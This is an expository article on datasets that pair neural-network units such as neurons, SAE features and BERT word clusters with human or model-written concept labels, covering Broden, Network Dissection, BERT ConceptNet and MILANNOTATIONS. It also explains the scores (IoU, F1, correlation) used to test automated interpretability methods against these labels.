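# Datasets that pair model representations with human concept labels, and their use in testing automated interpretability

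## What a pair of representation and concept label is

Automated interpretability methods describe in words what some part of a neural network represents. In most of them, a large language model is given texts on which that part is strongly active and describes what the texts have in common. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples of such descriptions.

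There is no known correct answer against which to check a description such as "legal clauses". Training adjusted the network's numbers until it predicted text well, and any detectors it now contains arose along the way, without names. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) gives this missing answer as one reason why tests of description methods have been so limited. Researchers have responded by building datasets that pair a representation inside a network with a label for the concept it supposedly stands for. Each pair serves as ground truth, the answer against which a method is judged right or wrong. It can do so only if the pair is correct, which depends on how its makers arrived at it.

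### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. A language model's input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one list for each token. Each of these lists is called an activation vector.

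A concept is a property of inputs that a person can recognise and name. Many neurons respond to more than one concept, which makes them harder to label. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few of the concepts are present at once.

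A combination of neurons corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a list of weights, one for each neuron. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a single number. For activations (3, 4) and weights (0.6, 0.8), that number is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. If the direction represents "striped", the number should be higher for pictures with stripes. Whether concepts lie along directions is still an open question. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) find support for the claim that some concepts do, but cite models in which others do not.

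A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such directions without any list of concepts to start from. It is a small network that learns to rewrite the activation vectors of a larger one. Each vector x becomes a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant offset, the d's are directions from a learned dictionary, and the f's are the activations of those directions on this input. An encoder computes the f's from x and sets negative values to zero, and a decoder computes the sum. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the f's, so most f's end up at zero. One dictionary direction together with its activations is an SAE feature, which some papers call a latent.

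The dictionary can have far more features than the vector it describes has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature activates on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge and references to it. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, so the sample contained no examples from which to label them.

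Features are often easier to name than neurons, but training does not force a feature to match a concept that people have a word for. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature that activates on apostrophes, but not all of them, so the label "apostrophes" is close but too broad. Other apostrophe features in the same dictionary cover particular contexts, such as the contractions "we'll" and "don't".

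Neurons, directions and SAE features each give a single number per input, which is the shared property that matters for testing. We call anything that does this a unit.

### The explainer and the scorer

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used one model to label features and another to test the labels, because there are too many features to read through by hand. They recorded the activations of SAE features over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, an explainer model received 40 activating excerpts, each 32 tokens long, and wrote a label. Labeling a million features this way costs about 200 dollars. A scorer model then received the label with a different set of texts and had to tell which ones activated the feature. This method judges a label by how well it lets the scorer classify texts, while other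 scorers use the label to predict how strongly the unit activates on each token.

The scorer's judgment is not ground truth. Feldhus and Kopf object that the scorer is also an opaque language model, so a high score may reflect its skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that it is hard to find statistically significant differences between SAE designs using automated interpretability scores. The designs may be equally good, or the scores may be too coarse to distinguish them. More scores of the same kind cannot settle which is true, but testing the scores on units whose concept is known independently could.

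### Two vectors and a score

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that 19 earlier methods of testing a label reduce to the same computation. It begins with a probe dataset of n inputs. Running the network on each input and recording the unit's activation gives a vector a of n numbers. Marking whether the concept is present in each input gives a second vector, c, of the same length. An entry of c can be 1 or 0, or the share of human raters who found the concept in that input. The label's score depends only on a and c.

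In a table of activations with one row for each input and one column for each unit, the vector a is a column. It holds one unit's activations over many inputs, and a label for the unit has to match that column. It is easy to confuse with an activation vector, which is a row and holds the activations of many units on one input.

The entries of c can come from a labelled dataset, paid raters, a model, or the prompts used to generate the inputs. An explainer-and-scorer pipeline also fits this scheme, with the scorer's guesses about where the label applies as c. This reliance on guesses is the weakness that Feldhus and Kopf refer to.

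Several scores need yes-or-no values, so the experimenter picks a threshold and counts the unit as active above it. The threshold might be set to include the top 5% of activations, or any activation above zero. Let A be the number of inputs that activate the unit, L the number that have the label, and B the number that do both.

- Recall is B / A, the share of activating inputs that carry the label.
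- Precision is B / L, the share of labelled inputs that activate the unit.
- F1 is 2B / (A + L), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is B / (A + L − B), the inputs that are both labelled and activating divided by the inputs that are either.
- Correlation needs no threshold. For each input, take the difference between the activation and its mean and multiply it by the difference between the label value and its mean. The average of these products, divided by the two standard deviations, is the correlation.

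F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Accuracy, the share of inputs on which unit and label agree, is a poor measure for rare concepts. Paulo and colleagues report that an SAE feature activates on less than 0.01% of texts, so a label that applied to no texts would agree with the feature on more than 99.99% of them.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the scores with an imaginary neuron that activates only on pets. The probe dataset holds six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron's thresholded activations are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Oikarinen and colleagues compare four candidate labels by recall, precision and IoU. The last two columns below can be calculated from the same six pictures.

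| Label | Marks on the six pictures | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | undefined |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, since every activating picture shows an animal, and precision does not distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". IoU and F1 are highest for the right label, "pet". Correlation also identifies it, although correlation is undefined for "animal" because that label applies to every picture. In a real example, the label "apostrophes" is too broad for the apostrophe feature, so it has high recall but lower precision. A common human test shows raters only the most strongly activating inputs and asks whether the label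 fits. This measures only recall, so labels that are too broad can pass. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores using altered labels, recall and precision each failed one test, while F1, IoU and correlation passed.

Papers differ on which measure they call precision and which they call recall. The definitions above treat the label as the prediction and the unit's activation as the truth. It is equally valid to treat the unit as a detector for the concept, which swaps precision and recall. Oikarinen and colleagues call the choice arbitrary and note that one of the earliest human tests of neuron labels reported as precision what they call recall. F1, IoU and correlation are the same under either convention.

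Even a perfect score may not identify which concept a unit represents. In the six pictures, "pet" and "dog or cat" have identical marks, so no function of a and c can distinguish them. Adding a picture of a hamster, which is a pet but neither a dog nor a cat, could. The concept a unit seems to represent therefore depends on the probe dataset. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which human annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions, depending on which dataset the example texts came from.

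The two vectors also don't show how the unit affects the network's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9b that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the restriction to inputs perhaps the most significant limitation of their framework.

### Three orders of construction

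A dataset maker can choose the labels first, choose the representations first, or build both together. The order matters because interpretability methods are used to answer different questions. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish methods for finding the role of a given component from methods for finding a component that matches a given concept. A third kind of method describes the content of a whole activation vector in words.

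When labels come first, people label inputs for a fixed list of concepts before anyone looks at a unit. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) start from images that people had already labeled for visual attributes. They count an SAE feature as active when its activation is above zero, and for each attribute they pick the feature with the highest F1. They treat the feature as the predictor, so what they call precision is recall in the definitions above. Labeling first suits methods that find a unit for a given concept, because c stays fixed and the test is which a matches it most closely.

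Such a dataset can also test methods that name a unit, if the best-scoring concept on the list counts as the unit's name. But a unit that stands for something nobody annotated will still receive the nearest available label. Some unit will also always match a concept best, and a larger dictionary of units makes a lucky match more likely. Klotz and colleagues correct for luck by subtracting the score of an SAE with random weights. They also allow several features to share one attribute, because "striped belly" may split into a feature for stripes and another for the belly region, neither of which scores well alone. Even after these corrections, a high score may come from a background that often appears with the attribute.

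A dataset maker who starts from representations isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts. The maker picks a unit, gathers inputs that activate it, and has people or a model describe what those inputs share. The resulting labels can test a method that names units, including units for concepts that no list would have contained. They are much less useful for testing a method that starts from a concept and searches for a matching unit, since a unit that hasn't been described might match just as well.

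The label is the less reliable part of the pair. Sharkey and colleagues warn that strongly activating examples often yield plausible descriptions even for arbitrarily chosen directions. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that many real units, especially polysemantic ones, have a single correct description. So if a method's label disagrees with the one in the dataset, the error may be in the dataset.

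Building the representation and its label together avoids this doubt, because the maker writes the label from the same specification that determines what the unit does. In *FIND*, Schwettmann and colleagues built more than 2,000 small functions with known descriptions. One scores words for their connection with plants and botany, so "garden" and "tree" should get high values and "car" a low one. Another maps countries to their capitals but returns "undefined" for those in South America. These functions test methods that label a given unit. A network with a known concept built into a known place could also test methods that search for the unit representing a given concept. However, a method that succeeds on designed functions may not succeed on units produced by training.

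Methods that read a whole activation vector need a different kind of pair. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to take in another model's activation vectors and describe them or answer questions about them. It works on a row of the table rather than a column, so its ground truth is a set of statements that are true or false of that row. Labels-first construction can supply these statements, since the maker can record a known fact about a text and then collect the vector that the text produces. Building the labels and vectors together also works if the maker plants the fact in the text or in the model. Starting from the vector hardly works, because a person cannot look at a few thousand numbers and write down what they contain. With any fact about the text, there is a risk that the vector does not contain it, because the model may not have encoded it or may have encoded it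 at another layer or token. A verbaliser that leaves the fact out is then describing the vector correctly, but the dataset counts the omission as an error.

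## Broden: concepts labelled in images before any unit is examined

Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, is the best-known dataset in which images are labelled before any unit is examined. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built it in *Network Dissection* to name the units of image-recognition networks automatically. Until then, researchers named a unit by asking people to look at the image patches that activated it most. This doesn't scale to large networks, as Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work. With Broden, people label the images once, and researchers can then run any number of networks on them.

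### Five collections in one

Broden merges five existing image collections and contains 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. For most concepts, annotators had drawn a mask marking exactly the pixels that show the concept. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A program labelled colours by giving each pixel one of eleven common colour names.

| Kind of concept | Where the labels come from | Average images per concept | Number of concepts |
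|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | computed by a program | 59,250 | 11 |
| Materials | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | 32 |
| Parts of objects | Pascal-Part and ADE | 854 | 234 |
| Objects | Pascal-Context and ADE | 491 | 584 |
| Textures | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | 47 |
| Scenes | ADE | 38 | 468 |

The categories add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one of them.

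The collections used different vocabularies, so Bau and colleagues merged synonyms until each concept corresponded to one English word. They ignored 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", and dropped concepts with fewer than ten images. They also removed positional distinctions. A black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. The merging limits how specific a unit's label can be, so a unit that responded only to left legs could at best receive the label "leg".

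### From activation map to label

Network Dissection matches units to these concepts. It works on convolutional networks, in which a unit applies the same detector at every position of an image and so produces a grid of activations, called an activation map. The procedure has four steps for each unit.

1. Run the network on all the images and choose a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
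2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image's masks, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
3. For every concept, compute the IoU between the marked pixels and the concept's masks over the whole dataset. Skip images that have no labels in the concept's category.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU is above 0.04. Otherwise leave the unit without a label.

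With Broden, the vectors a and c introduced earlier have one entry per pixel instead of one per image. This makes the test stricter, because the unit has to be active in the right part of the image, not just on the right image.

An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low. If a unit and a concept cover equally many pixels, an IoU of 0.04 means that less than 8% of the unit's pixels show the concept. But this is still far above chance. A unit and a concept that each covered 0.5% of the pixels independently would have an IoU of about 0.0025. The fixed activation threshold also keeps scores low for large concepts. If a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels and a concept fills 5% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even when every marked pixel shows the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed how many units received a label but not how the networks ranked.

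### Results and the check against human raters

To compare layers and networks, Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts that had at least one matching unit. Their main experiment tested whether single units match concepts better than arbitrary directions in activation space do. They took the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network trained here to recognise scenes, and replaced its 256 units with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. This rotation loses no information. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated units and 51.9% with the original ones. But the rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80%.

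The rotation also controls for chance matches, much like the SAE with random weights that Klotz and colleagues use. Random directions were tested with the same concept list, images and cut-off, and they matched far fewer concepts. So most of the original neurons' matches reflect something about the network.

Other results were what one would expect if the labels were correct. Colours and textures dominated the early layers, while objects and parts became more common in later ones. Networks trained to recognise scenes had a larger number of distinct detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because scenes are made up of many objects. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors, since it never received colour as input.

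Bau and colleagues also compared the labels with human judgment. They showed raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk 15 images for each AlexNet unit, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had earlier described the same units, and the raters did not know the source. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones in the last convolutional layer, compared with 37% and 82% in the first.

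The gap was widest for textures. Zhou and colleagues reported that, in the last layer, raters accepted 39% of the automatic texture labels, compared with 96% of the human descriptions. For objects, the figures were 75% and 90%. The algorithm gave the texture label "chequered" to a unit that people described as detecting "windows", and labelled another "crosswalk" that people described as "horizontal lines".

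Even the 71% figure is favourable, because the test covered only the 194 of 256 last-layer units that people had been able to describe. Raters also saw only strongly activating regions, so their votes measure only recall.

### Concepts missing from the list

Bau and colleagues warned that a unit will score poorly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks. Such a unit may get no label or a wrong one. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, examined a unit that Network Dissection had labelled "bullring". The unit responds to many kinds of sports field, including tennis courts and baseball fields, but not to football fields. Broden has no general label for sports fields, and "bullring" reached an IoU of 0.05, just enough to pass. Another unit seemed to detect vertical rails, which Broden does not annotate either. The best description available was "cradle or autobus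 or fire escape".

Broden can include a concept but have incomplete masks for it. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) found the object annotations in ADE20K, the scene collection that supplies much of Broden, too incomplete for their purposes. They paid crowd workers to add missing labels to 1,050 images. Missing annotations lower the score of a correct label. Suppose a unit marks exactly the 1,000 pixels that show pillows, but annotators outlined only 600 of them. The other 400 count as errors, and the IoU is 0.6 instead of 1.

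Skipping images that have no labels in the concept's category solves part of the problem of missing labels. An unlabelled cat in a texture photograph isn't counted as absent, because the photograph has no object labels and is skipped. But an object that annotators labelled in Pascal-Context and ignored in ADE still counts as absent from every ADE image that has other object labels.

Labels can also be wrong. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested which concepts SigLIP, a model that relates images to text, could not recognise. They used a 170-concept version of Broden that other researchers had cut into smaller images and repackaged. When they inspected the concepts with the worst results, they found that the annotations were at fault, and they discarded 27 concepts, including "clock", "mouse", "eye" and "mouth". They do not describe inspecting the other concepts. The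 errors may have come from the repackaging rather than from Broden itself, but anyone who used this version as ground truth would have blamed the model for mistakes in the data.

### One network, two probe datasets

Broden combines several datasets, which can be used separately to test how much a label depends on the images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the same method to explain a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, once with the 19,733 ADE20K images and once with the 10,103 Pascal images.

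Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons on both ADE20K and Pascal, and 60 of them received very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" on ADE20K, with an IoU of 0.069, and "horse" on Pascal, with an IoU of 0.171. Some other pairs of labels were close, such as "plant" and "potted plant". The researchers checked whether neurons with very different labels were polysemantic, responding to both concepts, and found that the label from one dataset usually had an IoU below 0.04 on the other.

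Directions were no more stable than neurons. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one direction on Pascal and another on ADE20K to separate the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it. Within its own dataset, a direction ranked an image with the concept above one without it about 90% of the time, averaged over the concepts. Yet the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A likely reason is that the datasets differ in what they contain. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images, so what tends to surround a dog differs too.

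They advise choosing a probe dataset similar to the network's training data. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used the indoor and street scenes of ADE20K to probe a network trained only to distinguish bird species. Among the strongest activations, one of the best matches was "pool table", a concept with no role in the network's task. Its IoU was 0.328, about eight times the cut-off in Network Dissection. When the probe dataset is badly chosen, a high IoU can therefore reflect a real match on those images but be of little use for understanding how the network recognises birds.

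Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether Broden's concepts are easier to learn than the scene classes they are used to explain. People often explain a prediction through simpler concepts, saying for example that a network recognises a bathroom because it recognises a toilet and a bathtub. This makes sense only if the concepts are easier to learn than the class. The researchers trained linear classifiers to detect the concepts from the features of a standard image network, and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%) and "bathtub" (11.1%).

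The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts, because the scene scores came from a network trained in full on those scenes, while the concept scores came from a linear classifier on top of a fixed network, often trained on few labelled images. Incomplete masks would lower the concept scores further. But even a concept that is hard to learn only because its labels are poor makes weak ground truth, since a unit that matches it may well be responding to something that often appears with it.

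In the last part of the study, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants, who marked which concepts from a list were present in an image and then guessed which of four scenes the network had predicted. Participants found 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts and 56.8% when it had 32, while the median time per image rose from 17 to 46 seconds. They guessed the network's prediction correctly 63% to 65% of the time, hardly better than the 60% reached by participants who saw example images instead of concepts. When asked how many concepts an explanation should use, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64.

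Ramaswamy and colleagues derive from this an upper limit of 32 concepts for explanations that ask a person to weigh many concepts at once. Network Dissection gives each unit a single label, so the limit is not a reason to shorten Broden's list. The fall in recognition is more relevant to dataset makers, because people who check an image against a long list overlook much of what is there, which is one way datasets end up with missing masks.

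### Combining concepts and generating masks

Mu and Andreas kept Broden's list but allowed labels to combine its concepts with "and", "or" and "not". One unit's label became "(water or river) and not blue". There are too many combinations to try, so the search keeps the ten best formulas at each step and extends only those. For 512 units of a scene-recognition network, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. The IoU of the "bullring" unit rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

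Some increase was inevitable, because a single concept is also a formula and so the best formula can never score lower than the best single concept. Inspecting 128 of the units by hand was more informative. Mu and Andreas judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% were polysemantic. In 28 of the 88 meaningful cases, the words in the formula had no obvious connection, as with the vertical rails, and a person still had to look at the images to supply the missing word.

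A formula also depends on how thorough the search was. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) devised an algorithm that is certain to find the highest-scoring formula within the usual restrictions. They found that where concepts overlap, 10% to 40% of the formulas from earlier searches were not the highest-scoring ones.

Dalal and colleagues instead drew labels from a much larger vocabulary, about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, and tested them on pictures from Google Images. A larger vocabulary can supply a better label, but the neuron may still respond to other things. The neuron labelled "central reservation" was active on 96% of pictures of central reservations, but also on 85% of pictures without one. Counting only activations above 40% of the neuron's maximum reduced the 85% to 20%.

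New concepts also need new masks, which are expensive to draw by hand. In a 2020 update of Network Dissection, Bau and others used a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects in images, to draw the masks, but it could outline only the concepts it had been trained on. In their work on open vocabularies, La Rosa and Gilpin use newer segmentation models that accept any list of words, so a user who notices a missing concept can add it and generate masks for it. La Rosa and Gilpin did this for a neuron that seemed to respond to shop windows, which ADE20K does not label. The neuron had previously been labelled "trade name", and adding the missing concept raised the IoU.

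On ADE20K, which has human masks, the generated masks led to similar scores. For the strongest activations, the mean IoU was 0.079 with generated masks and 0.070 with human ones, but the two kinds of mask agreed on only 56% of the concepts. Some disagreements were small, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others were errors by the segmentation model, which often mislabelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. The benefit of generated masks was clearer for the bird network, which had no suitable human masks. Participants in a user study rated the relevance of its labels on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 4.30 to labels based on generated masks and 1.51 to labels based on ADE20K.

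Generated masks remove the need for a fixed list of concepts, but they make the labels less independent. The vector c now comes from another neural network, so a mismatch between unit and label may be an error in either.

### Broden in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Broden, but now often use its images and masks without Network Dissection, which has become less widely applicable. As *CoSy* (2024) notes, the method needs masks and mainly suits convolutional units. *CE-FAM* (2025) uses Broden's images and masks to develop explanations of image classifiers, and *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) takes 4,503 images from the Pascal part and 3,578 from OpenSurfaces to study how transformers signal concepts. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests SAEs on annotated images that include the 47 texture categories, with labels for whole images only.

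Whole-image labels take less work to produce than masks, but they don't show which part of the image a unit or direction responds to. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) used Broden to measure how serious this problem is. They chose 148 object concepts and trained a linear classifier for each, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. For each object, they then collected images without it that the classifier had wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier with these as its positive examples. None of the images used to train the second "horse" classifier were labelled as containing a horse.

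On new images, the first classifiers averaged 81% accuracy and the second ones 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Much of what the first classifiers had learned was therefore an object's usual surroundings, such as the fields around a horse. Missing labels in Broden may exaggerate the effect a little, since some of the wrongly accepted images could contain an unlabelled object. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not enough to show that a direction represents its concept. The measures they propose instead include a comparison with the masks, which checks whether the direction responds to the pixels that show the object.

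## Labels written by people for BERT clusters and vision neurons

People labelled Broden's images without seeing any network's units. Other researchers start from the representation, showing people inputs that a network treats alike and asking what those inputs have in common. Each label then depends on one person's interpretation of one sample of inputs, so dataset makers need a way to check whether the interpretation is sound.

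### Word clusters in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) looked for concepts that standard linguistic categories, such as parts of speech, would miss. They labelled clusters of word occurrences for which BERT produces similar activation vectors, rather than single neurons. Each word occurrence is either in a cluster or not, so a cluster gives one value per input, like any other unit.

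The vectors came from 250,000 sentences of news text. Clustering needs memory that grows with the square of the number of vectors, and 200,000 vectors take about 400 gigabytes. Dalvi and colleagues therefore kept only about 210,000 word occurrences. They dropped function words and words that occurred either once or more than ten times, so the dataset doesn't cover how BERT represents the most common words.

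The clustering algorithm starts with each vector as its own cluster. At each step it merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster centres. The researchers stopped it at 1,000 clusters, a number they chose by trial because two standard methods gave unreliable results.

Three annotators then judged 279 randomly chosen clusters from BERT's final layer. For each cluster they saw a word cloud and the sentences in which the words occurred, and they answered up to two questions:

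- Is the cluster meaningful?
- Can the cluster and its nearest neighbour in the merging order be combined into a meaningful group?

Annotators could answer yes, no, or don't know. If they answered yes, they named the cluster, either choosing a name already on the list or adding a new one. Each name goes from general to specific, as in "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and a cluster can have several names.

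The annotators found 243 of the 279 clusters meaningful (87%), and 142 of the 187 combined pairs. They ended up with 174 different labels, 152 of which concern meaning rather than spelling or grammar. For example, two neighbouring clusters contain decimal numbers that part-of-speech tags put in one category, but one holds percentages and the other sums of money. Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing lists of concepts, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same tag. Part-of-speech tags matched 30% of the clusters, capitalisation matched 23%, and every other list matched less than 10%. A dataset built from those lists would have had no good label for many of BERT's clusters.

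To measure agreement, they used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second. On the first question, annotators matched the final answer for 92% of clusters. Kappa is much lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high here. Two people who each said yes to a random 87% of clusters would agree on about 78% of them.

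These kappas compare each annotator with the final answer, which the three annotators' own answers helped determine, so agreement between annotators was probably lower. The kappas also cover only the yes-or-no questions. Dalvi and colleagues give no agreement figure for the names, which later users would treat as ground truth.

The published dataset, BERT ConceptNet, contains 997,195 word occurrences labelled by a classifier rather than by hand. Dalvi and colleagues trained the classifier to assign BERT's activation vectors to the annotated clusters, and it reached 75% precision on held-out data. They then ran it on two million new sentences and kept only the assignments to which it gave a probability of at least 97%.

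So the labels of individual words depend on BERT's own activations, which matters when researchers use the dataset to test BERT. Dalvi and colleagues, in one such test, needed only 19 neurons to recognise the BERT ConceptNet category "Muslim names", compared with 74 for the category "person" in a conventional dataset. They conclude that BERT has neurons specialised for very fine categories. Part of the difference may come from the labelling, because the classifier had already discarded the names that were hard to recognise from the activations.

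### Replacing the annotators with ChatGPT

Labelling even 279 clusters by hand took a lot of work. *ConceptX* (2022) describes the same group's annotation platform, which saves some of this work by automatically labelling clusters that match a known linguistic category. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?* (2023), Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi had ChatGPT write all the labels. Their dataset covers BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT. According to its web page, QCRI's *Transformers Concept Net*, it contains 600 clusters per layer and 39,000 in total.

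Three people checked ChatGPT's labels, but only for the clusters in BERT ConceptNet, where they could compare them with human labels. They judged 90.7% of the labels acceptable (kappa 0.71) and 75.1% of the acceptable ones accurate as well (kappa 0.34), or 68% of all labels. In 75.5% of cases, they judged ChatGPT's label at least as good as the human one (kappa 0.56). They agreed fairly well on whether a label was roughly right but much less on whether it was exactly right, which is the judgment a benchmark must rely on to distinguish two good explainers.

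ChatGPT also named clusters that the earlier annotators had called uninterpretable. It may have found relations that people missed, or produced plausible names for groups of unrelated words. One could check by testing whether each name predicts which new words fall into its cluster.

People determined the ground truth by hand only for the comparison set in Transformers Concept Net, although Feldhus and Kopf list the dataset among those with hand-labeled ground truth. For the other four models and BERT's earlier layers, users have to assume that ChatGPT's labels are about as good as they were on BERT's final layer.

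### Free-text descriptions of vision neurons

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues collected human labels on a much larger scale for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). Their dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, has about 60,000 descriptions of 20,000 units in seven vision models. Four of the models classify images, two generate them, and one learned from images without labels. For each unit, the researchers took the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where its activation was in the top 1%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then wrote one sentence summarising everything in the highlighted regions. The researchers warned them that the regions might show one thing or several.

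Three workers described each unit. Workers needed a good record on the platform and had to pass a short test in which they chose the best description for two neurons. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid 8 cents, so wages for the whole set came to around $5,000.

For one neuron, the three descriptions were "objects that are in pairs", "the edge of two round things next to each other" and "two of the same object next to each other". These clearly refer to the same property, which Broden has no word for. For another neuron, they were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". "Long, thin objects" might describe what the other two have in common, or the workers might have looked at different images.

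Kappa does not work for free text, so Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which compares the words of two sentences using a language model's representations of them. Identical sentences score 1. Average agreement between workers ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, depending on which model's neurons they labeled. Some of this disagreement is only in wording, but BERTScore does not measure how much.

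The dataset served to train an automatic describer called MILAN. One network learned p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d to a set E of highlighted regions. A second learned p(d), the probability that a person would give that description to any unit at all. MILAN picks the description with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

Subtracting log p(d) favours specific descriptions, because a phrase such as "various objects" is likely for any unit and so its score gains little from the subtraction.

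To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues held out one network at a time and used BERTScore to compare the generated descriptions with the human ones. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on four classifiers, and Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. The logical formulas of Mu and Andreas scored at most 0.03, probably in part because BERTScore is higher for text worded like a person's description than for a formula.

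MILAN's scores are also higher than the workers' agreement with one another. On the ResNet trained to recognise scenes, for example, MILAN scored 0.31 and the workers 0.17. Hernandez and colleagues may not have calculated the two figures in exactly the same way. Another explanation is that a short description in common words can be closer to each of three people's sentences than those sentences are to each other. In these tests MILAN's descriptions were shorter than the workers' and used about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600. MILAN described one unit as "similar color patterns" where a worker had written "sea life".

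*DeViL* (2023) used the same test. Its describer averaged 0.382 on MILANNOTATIONS, compared with 0.381 for an ordinary image captioner trained on the same data and 0.362 for MILAN. People agree with each other too little on this dataset for a difference of 0.001 to show which method describes neurons better. *CoSy* points out that MILAN's dependence on this dataset makes it hard to use for other tasks.

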